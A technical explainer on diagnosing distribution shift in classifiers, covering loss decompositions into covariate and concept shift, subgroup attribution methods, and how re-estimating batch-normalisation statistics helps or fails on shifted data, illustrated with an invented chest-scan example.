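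With equal numbers of source and target examples, these weights are proportional to π(x) and 1 − π(x). A scan from the first hospital counts for more if it looks as though it came from the second, and vice versa. Both weights have an upper limit, whereas the ordinary importance weight pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) can grow without bound where source examples are scarce.

The weighted average loss on source examples estimates E_shared[Rₛ], and the weighted average loss on target examples estimates E_shared[Rₜ]. The unweighted averages are the ordinary validation and test losses.

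In the invented example, the shared distribution contains 79% easy scans and 21% hard ones. The model is wrong on 4% of easy scans and 40% of hard ones at both hospitals, so its error rate on the shared distribution is 11.4%. The table compares this with another invented case where the mix of scans stays the same, but a new labelling rule raises the model's error rate on easy scans from 4% to 20%. Overall error rises from 7.6% to 22.0% in both cases.

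| Invented case | Harder inputs (points) | Changed rule (points) | New inputs (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hard scans, same labelling rule | 3.8 | 0 | 10.6 | 14.4 |
| Same mix of scans, new labelling rule | 0 | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |

The changed-rule term separates the two cases cleanly. The division between the other two terms is less meaningful, and Cai and colleagues warn that it can be somewhat arbitrary. Most of the loss in the top row counts as "new inputs", even though hard scans made up a tenth of the source data. Before paying for new scans, the developers should count the labelled hard scans already in their source data.

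To make the estimates more reliable, the developers should use source examples that the pneumonia classifier did not train on, because overfitting would otherwise look like a shift. They should also split the pooled data into parts and score each part with a domain classifier trained on the others. The average of π(x) should be close to the target's actual share of the data. The bootstrap method, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gives a standard error for each term.

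### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew, and then on satellite images, where they did not know the cause. All standard errors in the table are below one point.

| Model and shift | Harder inputs (points) | Changed rule (points) | New inputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment: trained only on people up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
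| Employment: trained on too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images: ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images: DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Most of the employment model's drop in accuracy, from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, came from a change in the labelling rule. The team had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects whether they have a job. Suppose that 80% of graduates and 60% of other people are employed in both states. If 20% of people with the same recorded features are graduates in one state and 50% are in the other, their employment rates are 64% and 70%. The probability of the label given those features, p(y|x), therefore differs between the states.

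When the team added education as a feature and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This test was favourable because the team knew which feature was missing. The decomposition can show that the labelling rule changed, but finding the missing feature takes knowledge of the subject.

In the age experiments, a large new-inputs term did not rule out reweighting as a fix. The term was largest for the model trained only on people up to 25, and collecting data on all ages raised that model's accuracy from 66% to 73%. It was also largest when older people were underrepresented rather than absent, yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Weighting may have helped so much because the employment model was very simple, the kind for which Storkey expected weights to be useful.

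The task was to classify land use in the satellite images that *WILDS* splits by date. Raw images have too many dimensions for easy comparison, so the team used the values in the network's second-to-last layer as x. They compared ordinary training with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which trains a network to produce features that a domain classifier cannot use to distinguish source from target.

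As intended, DANN cut the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the changed-rule term rose from zero to 5.3 points, and accuracy on the newer images was no better than with ordinary training. This can happen when features that leave out information about an image's date also leave out details that matter for its label. The same feature values then correspond to different land uses in the two periods.

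### Which type of shift is more common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that concept shift causes most of the accuracy loss in tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census records). Research on robust models has concentrated on covariate shift instead. They applied the three-term decomposition to seven settings with 169 possible pairs of source and target. Concept shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 80%. The table shows one pair from each setting.

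| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi journey time | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
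| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an artificial covariate shift that the team created by changing the mix of ages within California.

The finding is strong for the data that Liu and colleagues studied, but those data cover only economic and traffic records, and about 150 of the 169 pairs come from US census surveys. Almost all the pairs compare places, and concept shift caused little loss in performance in the one setting that compares years. The count includes only large drops, so it may also leave out many mild covariate shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes concept shift as prevalent in tabular data, but its 7,650 shifts come from the same three census tasks, so it adds little independent evidence.

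The count also depends on which features the surveys recorded. Liu and colleagues suspected that language affected incomes in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. When they added a measure of English proficiency, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what they had counted as concept shift was therefore a difference in an unrecorded input. Adding it gave no significant improvement in South Dakota.

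Liu and colleagues argue that the labelling rule should be more stable for images, unless the labels are poor, because a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. They did not test this, and the argument applies poorly to some medical images, since a scan can leave out much of what determines a diagnosis.

General-purpose remedies deserve scepticism on tabular data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the study's revised version, compared 60,000 configurations, many of which used methods that train for the worst case over a range of possible distributions. These methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model and its settings mattered more than the details of the worst case.

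### Finding the affected subgroups and features

An average can hide a large loss in a small group, and knowing that the labelling rule changed does not identify the inputs it changed for. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to the source data and another to the target data, compared their predictions on the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to describe the inputs on which they disagreed most. For California and Puerto Rico, these were mainly college-educated people in fields such as business, finance and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group improved target accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

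Zhang and colleagues attribute a loss of performance to individual mechanisms in a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Suppose a change in the inputs alone would add 6 points of error, a change in the labelling rule alone 4, and both together 14. The inputs add 6 points if they change first and 10 if they change second, so their share is the average, 8 points, and the rule's share is the remaining 6. The method requires the correct graph and data on every variable in it, which developers often lack.

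SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, first tests whether covariate shift or concept shift has caused an unacceptable drop in performance in any sufficiently large subgroup. It does not need a causal graph. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the tolerable drop in advance. The method finds a candidate subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on the rest, because a subgroup chosen for its bad results will look bad partly by chance. If the test finds a problem, further tests check whether a shift in a few variables would explain it.

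One model for predicting patient readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. In a subgroup covering 42% of the new patients, covariate shift was associated with a 15.4-point drop. The leading explanation for both types of shift was the number of emergency visits. The team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. SHIFT keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out, so a small dataset may leave many to investigate.

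Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the features behind a changed rule. They argue that fitting separate models to source and target, as Liu and colleagues did, compounds the errors of both, especially when target labels are scarce. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model's score h(x) and adds a correction fitted to the labelled target data:

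corrected score = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are those whose relation to the label may have changed. In COVID-19 records, the method showed that respiratory failure had become less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. A poor source model can also produce non-zero corrections, so one version fits another correction shared by the source and target data and attributes only the remainder to the shift. The method works best if only a few features changed their relation to the label.

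### Limits of the diagnosis

The decomposition requires inputs that occur in both distributions. If a domain classifier can separate the two hospitals' scans almost perfectly, the changed-rule term is estimated from a few unusual scans, and if there is no overlap, the term is undefined. Using the network's internal features, as in the satellite study, can increase the overlap. But the result then describes those features, and as DANN showed, a different set of features can turn an input shift into a changed rule.

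Label shift also changes p(y|x), so the changed-rule term includes its effect. Cai and colleagues note that the same calculation works with y in place of x. If the change in label frequencies then accounts for almost all of the loss, label shift is the likelier explanation. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a linear model's squared error rises by the same amount whether the shift starts in the inputs or in the labels, so the size of the loss alone cannot identify the cause.

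Faults in data processing can also look like concept shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a model that predicts which users will leave a service. If a join between database tables fails, active users can appear to have no activity. Their behaviour and risk of leaving are unchanged, but the recorded value "no activity" now goes with a lower risk than before. Importance weighting assumes that the rule linking recorded inputs to labels is fixed, and it estimated performance much less accurately in this case than when the user population really had changed.

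Some procedures attribute to concept shift whatever performance drop other causes don't explain, without estimating directly how the labelling rule changed. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit-risk models, tests for a changed mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the rest of the drop to deterioration of the model itself, which is consistent with concept shift. But that remainder also includes any error from the earlier steps, including the effects of poor weights and of inputs that the source data barely cover.

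Without target labels, the developers cannot separate the two causes unless they make further assumptions. If the second hospital differed from the first only in its stricter definition of pneumonia, the scans and the model's predictions and confidence scores would have the same distributions as at the first hospital, but the model's error rate could be much higher. Lyu and colleagues describe the assumptions behind one label-free method as restrictive.

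## Why batch normalisation can make a network sensitive to shifted inputs

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages saved during training. If the second hospital's scans produce signals with different averages, the layers rescale them incorrectly, and the network may misclassify scans it could otherwise have got right. Developers can check for this mismatch without target labels.

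### How the layer works

A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, passes each image through a series of layers. Each layer produces many channels. The values in each channel, called activations, measure how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each position in the image.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that keeps every channel on a standard scale. During training, a network processes images in small groups called batches, and the layer does three things to each channel:

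1. It computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations over all the images in the batch and all positions in each image.
2. It subtracts the mean from each activation x and divides by the standard deviation: x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε). The small constant ε prevents division by zero.
3. It multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds an offset β: y = γx̂ + β. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights.

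The third step lets the network learn the most useful scale for each channel. The network could even undo the normalisation by learning a γ equal to the standard deviation and a β equal to the mean.

At test time, a patient's result should not depend on other patients' scans in the batch. The layer therefore replaces the batch mean and variance with stored statistics, usually a moving average over the training batches. The formula is otherwise the same, but μ and σ² are now fixed, so the layer applies the same linear function to each activation in every batch.

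If the test images come from the source distribution, the stored statistics are close to those of any large test batch, and switching to them does little harm. But *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that a moving average can lag behind the batch statistics even without a shift. Developers can check for this lag by recomputing the statistics on the training data and seeing whether validation accuracy changes.

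### One channel under a shift

In an invented example, one channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1. Its scale γ is 1 and its offset β is 0, so the layer only normalises. The output then goes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. At the first hospital, the activations follow a normal distribution with the stored mean and standard deviation, so half of them are positive after normalisation and pass through the ReLU.

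The second hospital's scanner produces images with less contrast, so the channel's activations now have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so the normalised values have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Zero is now two standard deviations above the mean, so only about 2% of the values pass.

| Scans and statistics | Normalised mean | Normalised standard deviation | Share passing the ReLU |
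|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, stored statistics | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Second hospital, stored statistics | −1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Second hospital, re-estimated statistics | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The channel's average output after the ReLU falls from 0.40 to 0.004, so later layers receive almost nothing from it. For example, an activation of 1.5 is high for the second hospital, but normalising it with the stored statistics gives −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. With statistics re-estimated from the second hospital's scans, it becomes 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A shift in the other direction is also damaging. If the mean rose to 4 and the standard deviation stayed at 1, about 98% of the values would pass through the ReLU, so the channel would respond almost everywhere.

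Re-estimation works perfectly here because the shift moved and squeezed all the activations in the same way. If the new scanner instead added so much noise that the highest activations fell in random places, re-estimation would again let half of the activations pass, but the wrong half. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) similarly objects that changing these statistics aligns only the overall distribution of activations and neglects shifts that differ between classes. Outside image classification, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, changed the periodic patterns in electricity-transformer data, and forecasting errors also stayed large even with re-estimated statistics.

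Developers can check a network by running unlabelled target scans through it and comparing each channel's mean and standard deviation with the stored values. *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) summarises these differences across a layer as the square root of the sum of their squares. A large value shows that the stored statistics do not fit the target scans, but it does not measure how many errors result, because some channels may have little effect on the prediction.

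### Internal covariate shift is a different idea

In the title of their paper, Ioffe and Szegedy credit batch normalisation with speeding up training by "reducing internal covariate shift". Internal covariate shift happens during training, when each update to the weights of the early layers changes the distribution of activations that later layers receive, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. It differs from the shift that occurs when a finished classifier moves to a second hospital, where the scans change but the weights stay the same.

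Ioffe and Szegedy showed that batch normalisation helps training a great deal. With it, one image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Later evidence weakened their explanation, which was that the layer stabilises the inputs to later layers. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained a network with random noise added after each batch normalisation layer. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, so later layers received even less stable inputs than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the same network without noise, and better than the one without batch normalisation.

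Santurkar and colleagues then measured how much each layer's gradient, the direction in which training adjusts its weights, changed when the preceding layers were updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that batch normalisation also helps training by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction.

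This dispute is about why training is faster. Neither side's evidence shows whether the stored statistics will suit new data.

### Results on corrupted images

The main evidence on stored statistics dates from 2020 and comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each type has five levels of severity. The usual score is the **mean corruption error**, or mCE, which compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network:

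mCE = 100 × average over 15 corruptions of (model's total error ÷ AlexNet's total error)

Each total is the sum of the error rates at the five severities. A score of 100 matches AlexNet on average, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but the resulting score is not an error rate.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained only on clean images. With its stored batch normalisation statistics, the network had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 and an average accuracy of 39.2% on corrupted images. Re-estimating the statistics separately for each corruption and severity lowered the mCE to 62.2 and raised accuracy to 50.7%. The re-estimation used all 50,000 images but no labels, and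 left every weight unchanged.

The stored statistics had therefore caused a substantial share of the errors, though not most of them. The team's ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on clean images. Corruption lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and re-estimating the statistics recovered 11.5 of them, a little under a third. Schneider and colleagues conclude that changes in the mean and variance explain most of the lost accuracy, which is more than this figure supports. However, some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because heavy corruption can destroy the details that identify an object.

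The improvement appeared in every family of networks among the 25 models the team tested, typically at around 10 points of mCE. It also lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with two methods for making networks robust to corruption, from 53.6 to 45.4. Two other papers reported similar results at about the same time. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 64.9 using only 32 images for each corruption and severity. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) reached an mCE of 60.28 by recomputing the statistics on each test batch.

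ImageNet-C suits this remedy unusually well, because every image in a group has the same artificial corruption. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, re-estimating the statistics lowered the ResNet-50's error rate only from 63.8% to 59.9%. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) still describes replacing the stored statistics as the first stage of methods that adapt batch normalisation layers to new data.

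Nado and colleagues also looked at how shifted activations affect a network's probabilities, which they evaluated with the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For each corruption of the CIFAR-10 test images, they measured how far the activations near the end of a small network had moved from their training distribution. The further the activations had moved, the worse the Brier score tended to be.

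That correlation alone is weak evidence of causation, because a severe corruption could both move the activations and hide the object. But recomputing the normalisation statistics on the same corrupted images moved the activations back towards their training range and improved the Brier scores, which suggests that the displacement itself partly causes the worse predictions.

Recomputing the normalisation statistics has to start early in the network. Recomputing them only in the last normalisation layer gave worse results than using stored statistics throughout. The mismatches in the earlier layers had already distorted the signal before it reached that layer.

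### Does the layer cause the problem or expose it?

If batch normalisation were the main reason networks fail on corrupted images, networks without it should do much better. Schneider and colleagues compared batch normalisation with two alternatives. Group normalisation computes a mean and variance over groups of channels within a single image, so it needs no stored statistics. Fixup sets a network's initial weights so that it can train without normalisation layers. The table shows mCE on ImageNet-C for networks of three depths.

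| Network | Batch normalisation, stored statistics | Group normalisation | Fixup | Batch normalisation, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

Both alternatives beat batch normalisation with stored statistics at every depth, but by less than five points, and they score at least seven points below batch normalisation with re-estimated statistics. Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation is not the reason networks are vulnerable to corruption. In their view, the other networks' activations shift too, but the effect is spread through the weights, where it is harder to correct. With batch normalisation, the shift appears as a difference between two sets of means and variances.

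The comparison is uneven, though, because only the re-estimated networks received information about the corrupted images. A hospital classifying its first scan from a new machine has no earlier scans from that machine to re-estimate from, so the stored-statistics column applies, and batch normalisation performs worst there. Re-estimation also helped little when the shift varied from image to image. On ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 object photographs, it lowered the ResNet-50's error rate from 78.2% to 76.0%, but the error rate was 70.8% with group normalisation and 71.5% with Fixup.

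Batch normalisation may also make a network learn worse features, in which case new statistics would not be enough. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared matching networks trained with and without the layer. The layer usually raised accuracy on clean images but lowered it on noisy images and on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to cause errors. On photographs of house numbers, for example, accuracy under one adversarial attack was 27% without the layer and 10% with it.

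Their results for ordinary shifts are more mixed. The table gives some of them for VGG networks, an older convolutional design. In the ImageNet row, a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

| Network and test images | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13, clean CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 64.5% | 43.6% |
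| VGG8, clean CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| VGG8, rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet with noise | 60.7% | 65.4% |

Batch normalisation made every type of noise more damaging on CIFAR-10, at every severity. But averaged over all 19 corruptions, it raised the error rate by only 1.6 to 2.0 points, and for many corruptions the difference was within random variation. It slightly improved accuracy on the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, which contains new photographs instead of altered ones. The cause of the noise results is also unclear, because noise changes the mean and variance of the activations, so out-of-date statistics could account for some of the loss without any fault in the learned features.

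*Counterbalancing Teacher* (Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues, 2022) suggests why the features themselves might be worse. When many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, training tends to find the one with the smallest norm. Normalising the inputs changes which set that is, in favour of sets that rely on low-variance features.

In an invented example, feature A is always twice feature B in the training data, and the correct output is ten times feature B. Of all the weights that fit perfectly, 4 on A and 2 on B have the smallest sum of squares, and with them feature A supplies 80% of each prediction. Normalisation gives the two features the same spread, so the smallest weights that fit make each feature supply 50%. If feature B disappears from the test data, the output falls by 20% without normalisation and 50% with it, whereas if feature A disappears, the output falls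 by 80% without normalisation and 50% with it. By this argument, normalisation is therefore harmful only when the low-variance features fail. The argument also applies only when there is too little data to determine the weights, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture.

In an experiment on this idea, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 3s after adding a red and a blue square to every 3. When they removed the squares from the test images, the network with batch normalisation failed badly, while the one without it remained accurate. The link to the theory is loose because the squares, which appear on every 3 and no 2, vary a good deal over the training set. Still, stored statistics alone can't easily explain the result, since maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that the batch-normalised network relied mainly on the squares.

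*Predicting with High Correlation Features* (Arpit, Xiong and Socher, 2019) describes an experiment in which each digit had its own colours in the training data and random colours in the test data. When batch normalisation was combined with a training method that discouraged reliance on colour, test accuracy swung widely from one pass through the training data to the next. Replacing the stored statistics with statistics from the test images removed the instability, so out-of-date statistics were probably the cause. With ordinary training, the same replacement left accuracy close to chance, because those networks had learned to recognise colours instead of shapes, which no change of mean and variance could correct.

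The evidence that batch normalisation's stored statistics cause problems is stronger than the evidence that the layer makes a network learn worse features. Replacing the statistics changes nothing else in the network, and it improved results across many models. The evidence for worse features is convincing mainly for noise, adversarial changes and deliberately planted clues. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) again found that networks without the layer resisted adversarial changes better, but they were noticeably less accurate on ordinary test images and harder to train.

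### Networks with layer normalisation

Many current image classifiers, including vision transformers, use layer normalisation instead. It computes the mean and variance from a single input's activations, both in training and at test time. It stores no statistics that could go out of date or need re-estimating, so the failure in the invented channel cannot happen in the same way.

Networks with layer normalisation can still be sensitive to a shift. If a new scanner halved all the activations for an image, layer normalisation would cancel the change. If it halved the activations in only some channels, the pattern across channels would change, and layer normalisation would pass the altered pattern to the next layer. In Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, networks with layer normalisation did worse than networks with no normalisation.

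*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that further training on new data changes the scale and offset of a vision transformer's normalisation layers more when the shift in the data is larger. This fits the view of Schneider and colleagues that other networks absorb a shift into their weights. The shift is also harder to inspect in these networks, because a developer has to train the network on the new data to see the change.

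Adapting these networks likewise means altering learned parameters. *MoETTA* (2025) alters those of the layer normalisation in vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts the scale and offset to make predictions on unlabelled test images more certain. That can improve accuracy, but it also changes the confidence scores that a failure detector uses, so a threshold chosen before adaptation may no longer give the same error rate.

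## When to re-estimate batch-normalisation statistics on new data

Replacing the stored statistics requires no labels or retraining, so it is one of the easiest remedies to try. On corrupted ImageNet images, it recovered a little under a third of the lost accuracy. On some other data it has made no difference or lowered accuracy, so developers should test it on labelled target examples before adopting it.

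### The procedure

For the invented chest-scan classifier, the developers would take five steps:

1. Collect unlabelled scans from many patients at the second hospital, and group the scans by scanner.
2. Run each group through the network in batches of at least 32, and compute every channel's mean and variance. Each layer should already normalise with its new statistics during this pass, because that changes the activations later layers receive.
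3. If there are few scans, blend the new statistics with the stored ones.
4. Save the result and use it for all later scans from that scanner.
5. Run the old and new versions of the network on the same labelled target scans, and compare their accuracy and calibration.

Step 4 prevents a patient's result from depending on which other scans are in the batch, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. When Nado and colleagues saved the statistics from the first batch of each kind of corrupted image and reused them for all later batches, performance was only marginally worse than with fresh statistics for every batch.

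Step 5 can work with a small sample because both versions classify the same scans. Only scans that exactly one version gets right help to compare them. Suppose that, of 200 labelled scans, only the new version is right on 21 and only the old version is right on 9, so accuracy has risen by 6 points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of error of about ±8 points, which is larger than the improvement. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki, 2026) uses this kind of paired test on 200 images to decide whether its method should keep a set of saved statistics.

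The usual measure of calibration is the **expected calibration error**. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin b, weighted by the number of predictions n_b:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With 200 scans and ten bins, each bin holds about 20, so the result is rough. The error can also be low for a network that predicts badly but has suitably low confidence. The developers should therefore also check the Brier score, which penalises uninformative predictions too.

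### Blending new and stored statistics

Schneider and colleagues blend the stored mean μₛ and variance σₛ² with the mean μₜ and variance σₜ² of n target images:

mean = N/(N + n) × μₛ + n/(N + n) × μₜ

variance = N/(N + n) × σₛ² + n/(N + n) × σₜ²

N is a **pseudo-sample size**, the number of images that the stored statistics count for. If N is 0, the formula uses only the new statistics, and if N is very large, it uses almost only the stored ones.

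With N = 16 and n = 16, each set of statistics has a weight of 16/32, or one half. The invented channel in the previous section had a stored mean of 2 and a variance of 1, while the second hospital's activations had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The blend is:

mean = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

variance = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

The ReLU then passes activations above 1.5, which make up 16% of the second hospital's values. It would pass 2% with the stored statistics and 50% with fully re-estimated ones. The table shows how the blend changes as the number of new images increases, with N fixed at 16. It assumes that the mean of the new images equals the hospital's true mean.

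| New images (n) | Weight on new statistics | Blended mean | Share passing the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.94 | 3% |
| 16 | 50% | 1.50 | 16% |
| 64 | 80% | 1.20 | 34% |
| 512 | 97% | 1.03 | 48% |

The best N depends on the size of the shift. Schneider and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each image supplies one independent value per channel. In that model, the expected squared error of the blended mean is:

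[N²(μₜ − μₛ)² + nσₜ²] / (N + n)²

The first term is the error from the outdated stored mean, and the second is the error from noise in a small sample. The total error is smallest when N = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)². If the mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best N is 16. In the invented channel it has moved by two standard deviations, so the best N is 0.25 and the stored mean should get almost no weight.

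In practice, every channel has to use the same N, even though some channels shift much more than others. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 images.

### How many images are needed

Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the batch-normalisation statistics of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Using all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2. Blending the statistics of a single image with the original ones lowered the error to 71.4, and eight images lowered it to 65.0, about four-fifths of the full improvement. One image can help because each channel produces an activation at many positions in it.

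The stored statistics matter most for very small samples. Without them (N = 0), the network needed about eight images to match its original performance. With or without them, performance improved little after 32 to 64 images. Nado and colleagues similarly found that batches of 100 gave most of the benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Eight images can be far too few for other tasks. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, classified microscope images of human cells into more than 1,100 classes, one for each genetic change. Laboratory conditions vary between experiments, which changes how the images look. Re-estimating the statistics for each batch raised accuracy on new experiments from 70.3% to 86.0%, and from 28.7% to 40.4% on a version of the data with fewer colour channels. But with batches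 of eight, accuracy fell severely and varied widely between runs.

The large gains came under favourable conditions. Each batch came from a single culture plate, so its images shared laboratory conditions, and the classes were balanced within each experiment. The method also groups images by plate during training, which may account for some of the gain.

### Batches that mislead the statistics

A batch's mean and variance depend on which classes it contains as well as on the scanner. In an invented example, a channel responds to haze in the lungs. Its activations average 3 on scans with pneumonia and 1 on scans without, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Half the training scans show pneumonia, so the stored mean is 2, and the ReLU passes about 98% of the activations from pneumonia scans. If every scan in a new batch shows pneumonia, re-estimation raises the mean to 3. This removes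 the difference the channel was meant to detect, and only 50% of the activations pass.

A prediction can also depend on the other patients in the batch. By the same calculation, a scan with an activation of 3 has a normalised value of 0.89 in a balanced batch, 0.26 in a batch with 90% pneumonia, and 0 in a batch with only pneumonia. Saving one set of statistics makes the result consistent, but it does not remove the bias if the collected scans had an unusual mix of diagnoses. Even thousands of scans do not help if 90% of the second hospital's patients really do have pneumonia, so re-estimation is risky under label shift.

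A batch from several sources causes a related problem because its combined statistics may not suit any of them. If the scans are split evenly between the two hospitals in the earlier channel example, the combined mean is 1.5. The ReLU then passes 69% of the first hospital's activations and 16% of the second's, compared with 50% for each hospital using its own statistics.

The two main papers from 2020 emphasise different measures, and their results on mixed corruptions seem to disagree. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, while group normalisation had an error rate of 57.3%. Nado and colleagues, who emphasised calibration, found that re-estimation still improved it on mixtures of up to 19 types of corruption. Both results can hold if re-estimation lowers the network's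 confidence without making many more predictions correct.

Mixed batches might also explain a conflict in the cell-imaging results. On the leaderboard for the *WILDS* version of the data, a method that re-estimates the statistics has 20.1% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. But Tong and colleagues found a large improvement when they re-estimated the statistics on single-plate batches. They do not say how batches were formed for the leaderboard entry, so this explanation is uncertain.

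Problems also arise when a network adapted to new images has to keep classifying old ones. Li Combeau and colleagues trained networks on a series of labelled domains, such as different corruptions or artistic styles, then adapted them to unlabelled images from the next domain. The table gives results, averaged over six benchmarks, for ResNets trained without storing old images. The first adapted row shows the median of up to 18 adaptation methods, and the last row is based on two of them.

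| Statistics used | Accuracy on earlier domains | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, no adaptation | 50.6% | 30.4% |
| Estimated on the new domain, used for all images | 39.3% | 56.4% |
| Estimated separately for each domain's batches | 64.7% | 56.7% |

Accuracy on the most recently learned domain fell by 27.5 points when all images shared the new statistics, but by only 0.6 points with separate statistics. Li Combeau and colleagues' own method saves statistics for each domain and uses each image's pixels and early features to estimate which domain it comes from. Hospitals usually record which scanner produced each scan, so they can select the right statistics directly.

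### Where re-estimation fails

Even a well-composed batch may not help. Nado and colleagues tested re-estimation on the replicated ImageNet test set, which Recht and colleagues built from new photographs. Re-estimation made a ResNet-50 less accurate but better calibrated. An ensemble that averages the predictions of ten networks became less accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

| Network | Measure | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
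|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble of ten | Accuracy | 65.5% | 62.1% |
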